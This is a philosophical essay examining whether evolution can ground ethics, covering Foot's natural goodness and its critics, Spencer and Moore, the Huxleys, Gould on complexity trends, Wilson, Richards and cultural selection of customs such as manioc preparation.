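Heylighen sees a primitive value system even in a cell membrane, which lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out. A swimming bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food falls or that of a poison rises. An animal spits out a bitter berry. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting a harmful action before it kills the organism. More complex animals have additional selectors that build on these. Pain makes a person pull away from thorns, for example, and imagining the pain lets her walk around the bush. Heylighen denies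 that people combine all these responses into a single score, since each mechanism deals with a different aspect of the situation.

This is a plausible account of why bacteria have something like goals and rivers do not. A thirsty animal looks for water, but a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. The account also explains how things can be good or bad *for* an organism without anyone having an opinion about them. But the fact that penicillin is bad for the bacteria that cause pneumonia gives a patient no reason to refuse it. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which is close to the psychological sense of the word. Explaining where preferences come from does not show which of them people have reason to act on.

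Someone who wanted guidance from the origin of value would also have to choose between survival and reproduction. The two can conflict, although Heylighen treats them as aspects of one process. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. It would probably live longer at sea, but it would leave no offspring.

Heylighen is mainly concerned with artificial intelligence. He argues that language models don't maintain themselves, so they have only preferences acquired from human text and feedback, and no drive to survive or dominate. He still wants them to apply the ethical values they have learned. He also says natural selection promotes selfishness. So he thinks some values are worth applying even in systems that don't maintain themselves, and he doesn't recommend everything that self-maintaining creatures evolved to want. Both judgments are reasonable, but neither follows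 from his account of where value began.

The forum essay *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* reaches a similar view by a different route. It argues that physicists and chemists never need to mention goals, while psychologists and sociologists can't avoid them, so goals, and with them the idea of "ought", must first appear in between, in biology. The author admits that this sense of "ought" lacks the normative authority people usually associate with the word, and that a critic could call it a redefinition. The author replies that engineers use the word this way when they say that a bridge ought to have beams of a certain kind, meaning that it will fall down without them.

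This is the goal-relative "ought" that applies to a traveller who wants to reach Grand Central Station. Biologists can explain how creatures with goals came to exist. But the essay then gives evolution and evolved beings a special role in ethics, and that conclusion depends on the authority the essay has set aside.

Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* (2009), tries to supply the missing authority with an explicit bridge premise. He argues that Aristotle, Kant and Mill all start from something that is in fact intrinsically valuable to every human being. He thinks evolutionary theory identifies what has this value better than they did, because what is intrinsically valuable to an organism is in effect whatever benefits its fitness. He says kin selection, reciprocal altruism and group selection extend this value to some other organisms, and cultural selection extends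 it to all human beings.

Suppose a man donates sperm, and the clinic uses it to produce forty children instead of two without telling him. He has twenty times as many offspring, but it is hard to see how his life is better. Felis could reply that fitness usually accompanies health, company and security, which do make a life better. But then the value of those things supports the premise, and fitness is only a rough sign of them.

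### Natural goodness

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is a more promising attempt to connect morality with facts about life, partly because it doesn't rely on fitness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018, updated August 2026), she built on her student Michael Thompson's ideas about how people understand living things.

Thompson starts with sentences like those in field guides, such as "the bobcat has four legs", which he calls natural-historical judgments. Such a sentence describes what he calls a life form, the way a kind of organism characteristically lives, and a three-legged bobcat is defective by that standard. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, explains that the sentence is not a claim about all bobcats or even most of them. It would remain true even if accidents left most bobcats with three legs.

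Not every such sentence supports a judgment of defect. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but Foot thinks that a blue tit without one may have nothing wrong with it, because the patch plays no part in how the bird lives. A peacock's tail attracts mates, so a peacock with a drab tail is defective. Foot's inference starts from what members of a species need in order to live as they characteristically do:

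1. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright and draw up water.
2. This oak has shallow roots.
3. So this oak is defective in its roots.

Foot thinks that anyone who sees something as an oak, and not just as a physical system, is already judging it by how oaks should grow. She therefore isn't trying to get a value from a neutral fact, so her inference is compatible with the is-ought gap. She also doesn't need to define "good" in the way that Moore attacks with his open question argument.

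Rosalind Hursthouse worked out the standards in more detail in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She evaluates plants by how well their parts and operations serve the first two ends below. More complex animals have a further end, and social animals have all four:

1. the individual's survival;
2. the continuance of the species;
3. the individual's characteristic freedom from pain and characteristic enjoyment;
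4. the good functioning of the social group.

The ways living things get food show how the standard differs from one kind to another. An oak feeds itself through its roots and leaves, so an oak with shallow roots is defective regardless of what other oaks do. Wolves depend on one another to hunt large prey, so a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed and has many pups. Levy (2009) lists this wolf among Foot's examples of natural defects, along with a deer too slow to escape and a honeybee that does not dance to show where food is.

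Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days, and who will both lose part of their harvest unless they help each other. Suppose one accepts his neighbour's help on Monday and stays at home on Tuesday. Foot would call this a defect too, because human beings need to be able to rely on one another. The defect is in the farmer's will, since he owes his neighbour a day's work and fails to respond to that reason to help, whereas a wolf that stays behind hasn't considered any reasons.

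Foot thinks that other animals go after good things that they see, while people go after what they *see as* good, and can be right or wrong about it. For her, this difference changes what counts as a good life for human beings, so choosing to have no children need not be a defect. In a late essay she discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to serve in the SS, knowing that he would be executed. He gave up his life and any chance of having children, but Foot thinks he chose rationally, and she would reject any theory of rationality that implied otherwise.

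### Lions and harmful human traits

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that other males fathered. The mothers then become fertile again sooner, and the new males can father cubs of their own. "Male lions kill the cubs when they take over a pride" reads like a sentence from a field guide, and the behaviour helps male lions reproduce. By the reasoning that makes the shallow-rooted oak defective, a male that spares the cubs seems defective too.

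Hursthouse's four ends leave some room to deny that a male lion that kills cubs is a good lion. Killing the cubs helps him reproduce, but it also removes members of the group and does nothing obvious for the continuance of the species. Since Hursthouse has no formula for weighing the ends against one another, the verdict is unclear. A simpler answer is to accept that the killer is a good lion, just as a tapeworm with strong hooks is a good tapeworm. Calling either animal good of its kind doesn't require anyone to be pleased about it or give anyone a reason to help it.

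Foot can't give this answer about human beings, because she wants the standard for a good human being to bear on what people have reason to do. In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi collects the cases that critics use against Foot. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people value high rank so much that it rules out any kind of justice, and that natural selection has disposed men to rape in some circumstances. Chrisoula Andreou points out that biologists have found plausible evolutionary functions for mothers killing infants of one sex. Scott Woodcock says that groups of altruists keep free-riders out most effectively by being hostile to outsiders. If such traits belong to the human way of life, people without them would be defective by Foot's standard.

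Other researchers dispute some of this evidence, particularly the claims about rape. But Moosavi thinks better evidence wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be surprising if the traits that raised fitness turned out to be exactly the virtues. It would also be strange to wait for the results, since people who oppose rape don't think their view depends on whether an inclination to it was ever an adaptation.

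### Knowing the human form from within

Foot's defenders reply that these critics have the wrong idea of a life form. Foot says that by "function" she doesn't mean what evolutionary biologists mean by an adaptation. Thompson defends a different conception of life forms, starting from cell division, which is reproduction in a bacterium but growth in a human being. Nobody can tell which is happening by looking at the dividing cell alone. He argues that to recognise anything as a living thing, people must already have some idea of how things of its kind live, even if that idea is partly wrong. Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright add that evolutionary biologists also need this concept of a life form to identify the living things they study.

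Moosavi finds this last step too quick. Chemists once thought of organic compounds as those that came from living things, and explained their special features by a vital force. They later made the same compounds from non-living materials, and modern organic chemists no longer appeal to a vital force. Biologists could likewise begin with an everyday idea of how bats live and end up with a theory that doesn't need it.

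The defenders also argue that people know the human form from within. A scientist from another planet could learn how humans digest food by observing them, but she couldn't learn that way whether a promise gives someone a reason to act. Lott argues that human beings characteristically live by practical reason, so understanding their way of life requires a sound grasp of reasons. No experiment can show that a reason is a good one. Hostility to outsiders may have helped our ancestors, but a person with good judgment can see that it isn't part of living well. Hacker-Wright similarly stresses that Foot says the human good is a distinct kind of good, and complains that many readers ignore this.

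This reply deals with the harmful traits, but it makes the theory look less like a form of ethical naturalism. If biologists describe the human form, the standard is natural but may endorse cruelty, whereas if people with good moral judgment describe it, the standard excludes cruelty but it is no longer obvious what makes it natural. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard doesn't rest on what is empirically typical, but argues that this is not a fatal weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends Jordan's 2026 book, *The Metaethics of Virtue Ethics*, as an overview of the continuing controversy.

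Moosavi proposes a different way to defend the claim to naturalism. If the goodness of an oak's roots is natural, and human virtue is goodness of the same kind, then virtue is natural too, even if studying biology doesn't reveal what the virtues are. Biological evidence still matters because it helps settle whether oaks have a good of their own. Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* supports the view that they do with the organisational account of function. On that account, roots have functions because of what they do for the oak, whether or not they once helped its genes to spread.

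Even if Moosavi's argument succeeds, people will still have to think about cruelty to learn that it is a vice. The theory would make moral goodness a natural property, but it would not make evolution's supposed target a guide to what is good. Facts about human beings would matter in a more ordinary way. Children, for example, need many years of care, which is why neglecting them does so much harm.

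Knowledge from within can also go wrong. Aristotle, whose ethics inspired Foot's theory, thought that some human beings were slaves by nature. Correcting him requires both facts about what enslaved people can do and a judgment about how others should treat them. Consulting his own sense of the human form might have made him more confident in this view.

Judging individuals by how their species usually lives can also misjudge those that adapt in unusual ways. In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat born without working front legs that learned to hop on its hind legs, and whose bones and muscles developed unusually as a result. Its way of moving seems defective by the standard of its species, but it served that goat very well. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, argues that the standard theory misjudges individuals with adaptive adjustments of their own,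 and offers an account that doesn't depend on what is characteristic of the species. This account would also suit people who live well in unusual ways, but it gives up the general statements about a species, such as "goats walk on four legs", that made Foot's standard look so objective.

### The wolf that could reason

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can step back from its impulses and ask why it should act on them. When the pack sets off after an elk, the wolf wonders why it should go too. Someone might answer that wolves need to hunt together, which is true.

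McDowell thinks a wolf that could reason might accept that wolves need to cooperate in hunting and still ask why it should join the hunt. Suppose a pack of eight usually brings down eighty kilograms of meat, and would get seventy-six without this wolf. If they share the meat equally whoever hunts, the wolf gets ten kilograms by going and nine and a half by staying behind. By staying, it would lose half a kilogram of meat but avoid the risk of being kicked by an elk. Wolves in general need to cooperate, but it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to cooperate today. General statements about a species rarely settle individual cases. For example, human beings have thirty-two teeth, but a particular person may have fewer.

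Saying that the wolf will be defective if it stays behind isn't enough either, because a creature that can reason may want to know why it should care about being a good wolf. McDowell concludes that once an animal has reason, the nature of its species no longer has authority by itself over what the animal does. He thinks people can still have reasons beyond self-interest, because a good upbringing gives them a second nature, which includes the ability to see that someone's need is a reason to help. Facts about human biology remain relevant to their deliberations but don't settle them.

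Foot answers that the wolf may have too narrow an idea of what a reason is. If it thinks only its own desires and interests can give it reasons, it won't find one for hunting. Foot rejects that view, partly because of Warren Quinn's argument that, if it were true, a person with vicious desires would be rational to pursue them efficiently. She thinks considerations of justice and friendship are reasons in their own right. The others have risked injury to feed the wolf all winter, and that is a reason to join them.

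This seems right as far as it goes, but the reason is fairness to the other wolves. It would apply equally to a reasoning animal whose ancestors had hunted alone, if it had come to live with others and share their food. Levy argues that natural goodness is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality, even if it describes some kind of goodness. Foot's defenders can reply that they never meant people to treat a trait's naturalness as a premise in their reasoning. On their view, human nature helps to determine what good reasoning is for human beings. But the difficult task is then to judge which reasons are good, and people did that long before anyone had a theory of life forms.

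The dispute continues. Internet Infidels' *Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism* (2026) presents the theory as an example of a morality that can be rationally justified without God, and answers several objections, including one about is and ought. Another objection is named after Dostoevsky's Underground Man, who insists that a person may knowingly choose what is bad for him to prove that he is free. He raises a harder problem than the wolf does, because even proof that virtue would benefit him might not persuade him to be virtuous.

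### Whether biological ends serve the organism

William FitzPatrick objects to the theory even before it is applied to human beings. In *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), as Moosavi reports, he argues that the ultimate biological end of an organism's traits is to replicate its genes. Such traits often help the organism too, but they needn't. Male elephant seals fight for exclusive access to females, and some are seriously injured or die. The fighting has a biological function because it spreads the winners' genes, but it is hardly good for the seals. FitzPatrick concludes that function and welfare are different, and that Foot is wrong to explain one in terms of the other.

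The t-haplotype in house mice is an even clearer case. Selection favours it because a male with one copy passes it to most of his offspring, so on a selected effects account, its function is to bias inheritance. A mutation that stopped this bias would make the t-haplotype malfunction but would not harm the mouse.

Moosavi replies that Foot means flourishing, not comfort, and that a life of violent competition may be the characteristic life of a male elephant seal. This reply protects Foot's definition but makes it less clear why flourishing matters. If a seal can flourish while bleeding to death, then the fact that a way of life would make a person flourish gives that person little reason to choose it. Foot needs human flourishing to be something people have reason to want, and she gets this by including virtue and good judgment in it from the start.

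FitzPatrick's claim that the ends of living things ultimately serve genes can also be disputed. Moosavi cites biologists and philosophers who want to put the organism back at the centre of evolutionary theory, because organisms adjust to new conditions as they develop and so influence which variations selection can act on. Others think the gene-centred theory can accommodate these findings. If the organism belongs at the centre, an elephant seal may have a good of its own. A bull will still have to fight to breed, and one that avoids every fight may live longer, suffer less and leave no pups. Biologists can predict which kind of bull will have more descendants, but they can't infer from this which one has the better life.

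## Evolutionary progress as a moral standard

Even if no single species supplies a moral standard, the history of life as a whole might supply one. Life on Earth began with single cells and now includes octopuses, elephants and people. If that history leads towards something better, people may have reason to help it continue. On this version of the direction claim, evolution's target is a higher kind of life. The authority claim then looks easy to defend, since nobody needs a further reason to prefer the better to the worse. It is harder to show that later forms of life are better, and to say by what measure.

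### Spencer's argument

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He thought moral rules were losing the authority they had drawn from religion, and he wanted to give them a scientific basis instead.

Spencer begins with conduct, which he defines as acts adjusted to ends. A microscopic pond creature swims about at random, so how long it lives depends on chance. A cuttlefish chases fish and hides from larger animals in a cloud of ink, so it depends less on chance. Spencer measures the difference as a quantity of life, which is life's length multiplied by its breadth, or roughly how much the animal does in a given time. An oyster may live longer than a cuttlefish but still have less life in total, because it does so much less.

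The opening chapters contain an argument with roughly these steps:

1. More evolved conduct is better adjusted to its ends, and so produces more life for the agent, its offspring and its fellows.
2. In the most evolved conduct, each individual lives fully without preventing others from doing so, and helps them. This is possible only in a permanently peaceful society.
3. People call conduct good when it serves these same ends.
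4. So the conduct that people call good is the more evolved conduct.
5. They are right to call it good only if life brings more pleasure than pain.
6. Life does bring more pleasure than pain.
7. So more evolved conduct is better.

Spencer supports the fifth step by pointing out that pessimists and optimists disagree about whether life is worth living but apply the same test, which is whether it contains more pleasure than pain. He also argues that people would no longer condemn assault if cuts and bruises felt pleasant and left the victim stronger, and concludes that its badness must lie in the pain it causes.

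The sixth step is a factual claim. Spencer later argues that pleasure generally accompanies healthy activity, because animals that enjoyed what harmed them would have died out. But this doesn't show that pleasure exceeds pain. An animal that spends most of its life hungry and afraid may survive well, because hunger makes it look for food and fear keeps it away from predators.

### How far Moore's charge is fair

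G. E. Moore discusses Spencer in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He quotes the end of Spencer's own second chapter, where Spencer says evolutionary theory implies that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Up to that point, Spencer has argued only that peaceful conduct is more evolved. Moore objects that Spencer omits the essential step from "more evolved" to "better" and seems not to notice that it needs proof.

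The charge is fair to that passage, but not to the whole book. Moore himself says that Spencer's next chapter contradicts the passage by making the value of more evolved conduct depend on whether life is pleasant. On that view, if life were mostly misery, conduct that prolonged it would be worse, however evolved it was. Moore concludes that Spencer's main view is hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself, and that Spencer uses evolution as a guide to how people can get the most pleasure.

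Moore's next objection does more damage. Spencer thinks that more life is better provided that life contains a surplus of pleasure. But

total pleasure = quantity of life × average surplus of pleasure per unit of life.

Suppose one life contains 100 units of activity with an average surplus of pleasure of 1 per unit, and another contains 40 units with an average surplus of 5. Both are worth living. The first contains more life, but the second contains more pleasure, with a total of 200 against 100, so a hedonist must prefer the second. If Spencer prefers the first, he values the quantity of life for its own sake, and he has given no argument for that. To avoid the choice, he would have to show that more evolved lives are always pleasanter in total, which Moore calls an extremely difficult generalisation.

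Another weakness of Spencer's argument about assault is that it supports only the view that pain is bad. Someone can accept that view and still think that knowledge or fairness is good for its own sake.

Henry Sidgwick, who taught Moore, had anticipated parts of this criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Sidgwick had used a form of the open question argument against Spencer in passing. In *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876), he observed that if evolution produced people's moral principles, it produced all the competing ones. A principle's evolutionary origin therefore can't show that it is truer than its rivals.

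### Peace, charity and the Poor Law

Many people remember Spencer as a defender of ruthless competition, and some of his writing supports that reputation. The philosopher Michael Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, quotes an 1851 passage in which Spencer attacks the Poor Law, the English system of public relief. Spencer calls its defenders "spurious philanthropists" and says that relief encourages the reckless and incompetent to multiply.

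*The Data of Ethics* has a different emphasis. Spencer treats war as a sign that conduct is not fully evolved. He says the word "goodness" brings to mind above all a person who helps the sick recover and the unfortunate support themselves again. He could consistently praise such help while opposing the Poor Law because he distinguished voluntary aid from state relief.

*Jungle versus Garden*, a short account of the dispute between Spencer and T. H. Huxley, says that Spencer took the absence of government among animals as a model for human society. His 1879 argument doesn't depend on that model. If pleasure is the final test, the case against the Poor Law requires three factual claims: that relief leads poor people to have more children, that the children inherit their parents' faults, and that the later misery outweighs the misery relieved. If any of these is false, Spencer's own standard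 may favour relief.

His measure of progress also favored his own society. He wrote of higher and lower races, and considered a European trader's business more evolved than anything a "savage" did. Moore mocks the similar belief that Europeans had proved their superiority by outliving Native Americans. "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," he writes, and natural selection implies no superiority beyond that.

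### T. H. Huxley's garden

The biologist T. H. Huxley was Darwin's most famous public defender, so many people were surprised when he argued in an 1893 Oxford lecture that moral progress means opposing the struggle for existence. In *Man’s Place in the Cosmos*, a review from the same year, Andrew Seth wrote that the conclusion seemed like a recantation.

Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also thought the word "fittest" misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew much colder, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

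Huxley called the general course of nature the cosmic process, which in living things works through competition for survival. He contrasted it with what he called the ethical process, by which people restrain themselves, help one another and try to make as many as possible fit to survive.

Huxley describes the garden that people associate with the lecture in the *Prolegomena*, an introduction he added in 1894. Someone has walled off a patch of land on the Sussex downs, cleared it of native plants and filled it with foreign ones. Plants outside the wall compete, and only those suited to the conditions survive. The gardener instead changes the conditions inside to suit the plants, giving each one space and protecting it from frost. If the gardener left, the weeds would soon return. Improvement doesn't require a struggle for existence, since gardeners turned wild kale into cabbage by choosing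 which plants to keep.

Critics objected that the gardener is part of nature too. Huxley says in his preface that he wrote the introduction to remove the apparent paradox that ethical nature, though "born of cosmic nature", opposes it. He admits that nature produced people and so, indirectly, everything they build. But he argues that products of the same process can conflict, as when the wind strains a bridge and the tide weakens its foundations. He maintains that such conflict is real even if logic forbids it.

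Huxley had no need to apologise, because one product of a process can work against another without contradiction. In mice, for example, natural selection favoured both the t-haplotype and the genes that suppress it. Huxley explains that the ethical process began because, within certain limits, sympathy among a group's members helped it compete with other groups. Within a group, morality restrained the self-assertion that would have helped one member at another's expense.

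Huxley can't treat opposition to nature as a sign that something is good, because a garden is only as good as the gardener's aims. He compares the garden to an English colony in Tasmania, and imagines an administrator who would begin by removing the colony's native rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants". Huxley does not criticize this. He objects only when the administrator goes on to weed out weak colonists, because nobody could tell which children would make good citizens, and because people who did such things would destroy the sympathy that holds society together. Both objections are good, but the second applies equally to the treatment of the Tasmanians.

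### Julian Huxley's reply

Fifty years later, Huxley's grandson Julian, also a biologist, gave a lecture in the same Oxford series. In *Evolutionary ethics*, Julian Huxley (1943) argued that the conflict between evolution and ethics depended on too narrow an idea of evolution and too fixed an idea of ethics. On his account, evolution has passed through physical and biological phases into a human one, in which people pass on ideas as well as genes and can choose their aims. He saw ethics as part of how evolution continues in this phase, so people who restrain competition are not fighting evolution as a whole.

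This makes the conflict less stark, but it doesn't tell people which aims to choose, since tyrannies belong to the human phase too. Julian Huxley needed a way to pick out one direction from all those evolution has taken. In a passage Ruse quotes, Huxley points to the line that led to higher levels of organisation, and eventually to beings who find some experiences valuable in themselves. He calls this the "most desirable direction of evolution", but not its purpose, because nobody consciously intended it. He concludes that it is right to promote the fuller realisation of higher values.

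The argument depends on the word "desirable". Evolution has also gone in the direction of parasites that have lost their eyes and limbs, and Huxley sets that direction aside because he thinks conscious experience and its values are worth more. He may well be right, but someone who agrees with him can reach his conclusion without studying evolution. The philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar complaint in 1944. Ruse (2017), in *Darwin Made Me Do It*, quotes him as "unable to see" that the theory of evolution bears directly on whether anything is intrinsically good.

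Defenders of evolutionary progress also disagreed about politics. Spencer wanted the state to do very little, while Julian Huxley wanted scientific planning. Huxley praised the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's dam-building programme, and thought that UNESCO, the United Nations body he helped to found, should follow evolutionary principles. Both men could describe their political programmes as the next stage of evolution, which suggests that even if evolution has an upward direction, it does not settle most political questions.

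### Whether there is an upward trend

Evolutionary progress must also be real if it is to guide anyone. E. O. Wilson thought it plainly was. In a 1992 passage that Ruse quotes, he says living things have, on average, become more complex and more numerous over time.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how the average complexity of living things could rise without any tendency towards complexity. Life had to start about as simple as a living thing can be, so it had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side. The drunkard is as likely to stagger one way as the other, but he can't go through the wall, so on average he drifts away from it.

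In a small example of the effect, sixteen lineages start at complexity 1, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up by one. The other half move down by one, or stay where they are if they are already at the minimum. The table gives the number that chance would produce on average.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
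| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The average more than doubles and the most complex lineage reaches level 5, although no lineage above the minimum is more likely to go up than down. At every step, the average rises by half the proportion of lineages at the minimum, because only those lineages can go up but not down. The minimum always has at least as many lineages as any other level, much as bacteria remain extremely common today. Wilson could therefore be right that average complexity has risen but wrong to infer that evolution favours complexity.

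Biologists can test for a real tendency by looking at lineages far enough from the wall to evolve in either direction. Daniel McShea did this in the 1990s with the backbones of several groups of mammals and found no general bias towards complexity. Others have found biases in particular traits. John Alroy reported in 1998 that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9 per cent heavier than older species in the same genus. Adamowicz and colleagues found in 2008 that many separate lineages of crustaceans had evolved more specialised sets of limbs. So some trends are real, but none of these studies establishes one for life as a whole.

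Richard Dawkins defended another kind of progress in a 1997 review of Gould's book. He measured progress by how well organisms are adapted to their own way of life, and thought it parochial to measure it by complexity or resemblance to human beings. When predators become faster, selection favours faster prey, which then favours still faster predators. Such an arms race can produce steady improvement for millions of years. But a gazelle that is faster than its ancestors is no safer if cheetahs have improved too, and by this measure a tapeworm with better hooks is also an improvement.

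Gould thought intelligence was a fluke, and argued that consciousness would not have evolved on Earth if a catastrophe had not killed the dinosaurs. Others disagree. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, points to features that evolved more than once, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, and thinks something like human intelligence was likely to appear eventually. If he is right, evolution may tend to produce minds in at least a few lineages, and people who value minds would have reason to be glad. But a result isn't valuable just because it was likely, since parasites have also evolved many times.

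Evolution may have been progress so far, but Moore says in *Naturalistic Ethics* that evolution from lower to higher is a temporary historical process, and that the same laws of nature would reverse it in other conditions. Anyone who wanted to continue the progress would also already need a moral standard to tell which of the many changes were improvements. Moore allows that evolutionary theory can help people find out what they can achieve and by what means, which is how the evidence reading uses it.

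### Wilson and the four projects

Wilson wanted biology to do much more. In *Sociobiology* (1975), he suggested that the time might have come to take ethics temporarily out of the hands of philosophers and "biologicize" it. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, replied in an essay of 1994 that this proposal runs together four projects:

- **Explaining morality.** Biologists can help to explain how people came to have moral feelings and rules.
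- **Supplying facts.** Biological findings can lead to new moral conclusions when people combine them with principles they already accept.
- **Settling the status of ethics.** Biology might show whether moral claims are objective, or whether they can be true at all.
- **Supplying basic principles.** Biology might reveal new fundamental principles that people should adopt.

Kitcher welcomed the use of biology to explain morality and supply facts, but rejected Wilson's attempts to use it for anything more. In a later essay that Ruse quotes, Kitcher is less sure that evolution has no bearing on the status of ethics, and says the answer depends on historical details that nobody yet knows. Ruse accuses him of hedging. Ruse's own view of the status of ethics is that morality is a useful illusion.

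Wilson's defence of rainforests shows why the separation matters. He argued that humans need biodiversity, so they ought to preserve it. When critics complained that he had gone from "is" to "ought", he answered that scientists often move between kinds of talk, such as from the motion of molecules to the temperature of a gas. But physicists have a tested principle that links molecular motion to temperature. Wilson's argument also needs a linking principle, and he could easily use the principle that people ought to protect what human beings need. With that principle added, his argument is a good example of biology supplying facts, and it doesn't depend on evolutionary progress.

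He tries to supply a basic principle by appealing to the survival of the human gene pool. If a disaster left only a few people alive, and the only woman young enough to have children did not want any, treating the gene pool's survival as the highest value would mean that the others ought to force her. Most people would rather give up the principle than accept that conclusion, and nothing in biology shows that they are wrong.

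### Richards's defence

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science, tried to justify moral claims by appealing to one product of evolution, people's concern for others. His paper *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986) revises the theories of Darwin and Spencer. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution has given human beings a disposition to act for the good of their community.
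2. Acting for the good of the community is what people mean by acting morally.
3. So evolution has made human beings moral beings.
4. When a situation has a certain structure, people can infer that whatever is appropriate to it ought to happen.
5. So human beings ought to act for the good of their community.

Richards relies on kin selection and selection between groups to support the first step. Critics can accept that concern for the community evolved and point out that other dispositions did too, including aggression. Richards anticipated this objection and replies that if evolution made people aggressive, it follows only that we should *expect* them to attack one another. On his view, "ought" has a moral sense in his conclusion because concern for the community is moral and aggression is not. But then a judgment about what counts as moral, not evolutionary history, determines which disposition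 to follow and which to resist.

That judgment is open to challenge. People who ask whether they should betray a friend for the good of their community don't seem to be asking whether the good of the community is the good of the community. It is also unclear which community Richards means. A slaveholding town could consider hiding a runaway slave an offence against its common good. The philosopher Alan Gewirth raised a related objection in *The Problem of Specificity in Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), arguing that evolutionary theory can't establish which particular duties people have.

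The fourth step is the weakest. Richards gives the example that if lightning has struck, thunder ought to follow. Here "ought" means that thunder is to be expected. If none comes, the observer was mistaken or too far away to hear it, and no wrong has been done. But when a man walks past a drowning child, people criticise him rather than just revising their expectations of him. Richards replies that the meaning of "ought" depends on the context, and that in a moral context it is a moral "ought". But a person can recognise that others call a situation moral and still ask why she should do what they consider appropriate. To answer her, Richards needs a bridge premise, such as that people have reason to act on the concern for others that evolution gave them.

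Richards has another defence, which doesn't depend on the thunder example. Every moral theory has to stop somewhere, he argues, and philosophers who defend their first principles end up appealing to facts about what thoughtful people believe and do, so if that is a fallacy, everyone commits it. He is right that justification has to stop somewhere, but it can stop at a moral judgment, such as that cruelty is wrong, instead of a fact about what people believe. Richards could begin from the judgment that the good of others matters. Evolution would then help to explain why people care about others, but it wouldn't justify their doing so.

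In his 2017 essay, Ruse places Richards with Spencer, Julian Huxley and Wilson among thinkers who find value in the world itself. He respects this view but doesn't share it. He would be outraged if a mining company tore the tops off the mountains around Stellenbosch in South Africa, but he doubts he would care about one more ugly factory in Gary, Indiana. This makes him suspect that he reads his values into the world. His reactions are weak evidence for this, since a person may fail to notice value in an ugly place, or the mountains may have more of it. They also don't affect the 1986 argument, which begins with a human disposition and would work equally well if mountains had no value.

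## Cultural selection and the authority of tradition

Customs may be a better source of guidance than the history of life as a whole, because people developed them while dealing with human problems. A custom that has lasted a thousand years has survived famines, wars and changes of ruler. A defender of tradition can therefore make a modest version of the direction claim, that cultural evolution tends to keep practices that work. Whether this is true depends on how customs spread and why some die out.

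### How selection acts on customs

Customs vary because people make mistakes, experiment and meet strangers. They spread because people selectively copy one another. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes learners' biases towards copying people who succeed at a task, people whom others admire, people who resemble them, and the majority. Smaldino argues in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) that people prefer to copy whichever group knows more about local conditions.

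These biases save people from working everything out for themselves, but they also spread useless habits. A boy who wants to hunt like the best hunter in the village can't tell which of the man's habits matter, so he may copy the hunter's lucky necklace as well as his arrowheads.

Copying the majority has a less obvious effect. Suppose each child looks at three adults at random and does what most of them do. If a share *p* of the adults follow a custom, the share of children who adopt it is

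*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

In a village where 60 per cent follow the custom, the share rises to 65, 72 and then 80 per cent over three generations. In a village that starts at 40 per cent, it falls to 35, 28 and then 20. This happens whether the custom is useful or harmful. But the two villages become more different from each other and more uniform internally, which makes selection between groups more powerful.

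Groups compete by conquering their neighbours, growing faster, attracting migrants or succeeding in ways that others imitate. This competition usually spreads practices slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used reports from New Guinea to estimate that the share of groups breaking up or dying out in each generation varied from about 2 to 31 per cent. They calculated that a practice that helped its group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. Such competition could have shaped old rules about marriage and land, but it has had little time to shape how people respond to the contraceptive pill.

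### Manioc and cyanide

Henrich's best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the fibre and the starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes up much of their time, and they can't say what most of the steps are for.

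A woman who tested the traditional method of preparing manioc might well abandon it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting that follows a large dose of cyanide, so she would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. But enough cyanide would remain to damage her thyroid and nerves over several years, and by the time she fell ill, she would have little reason to blame the manioc. Portuguese traders took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

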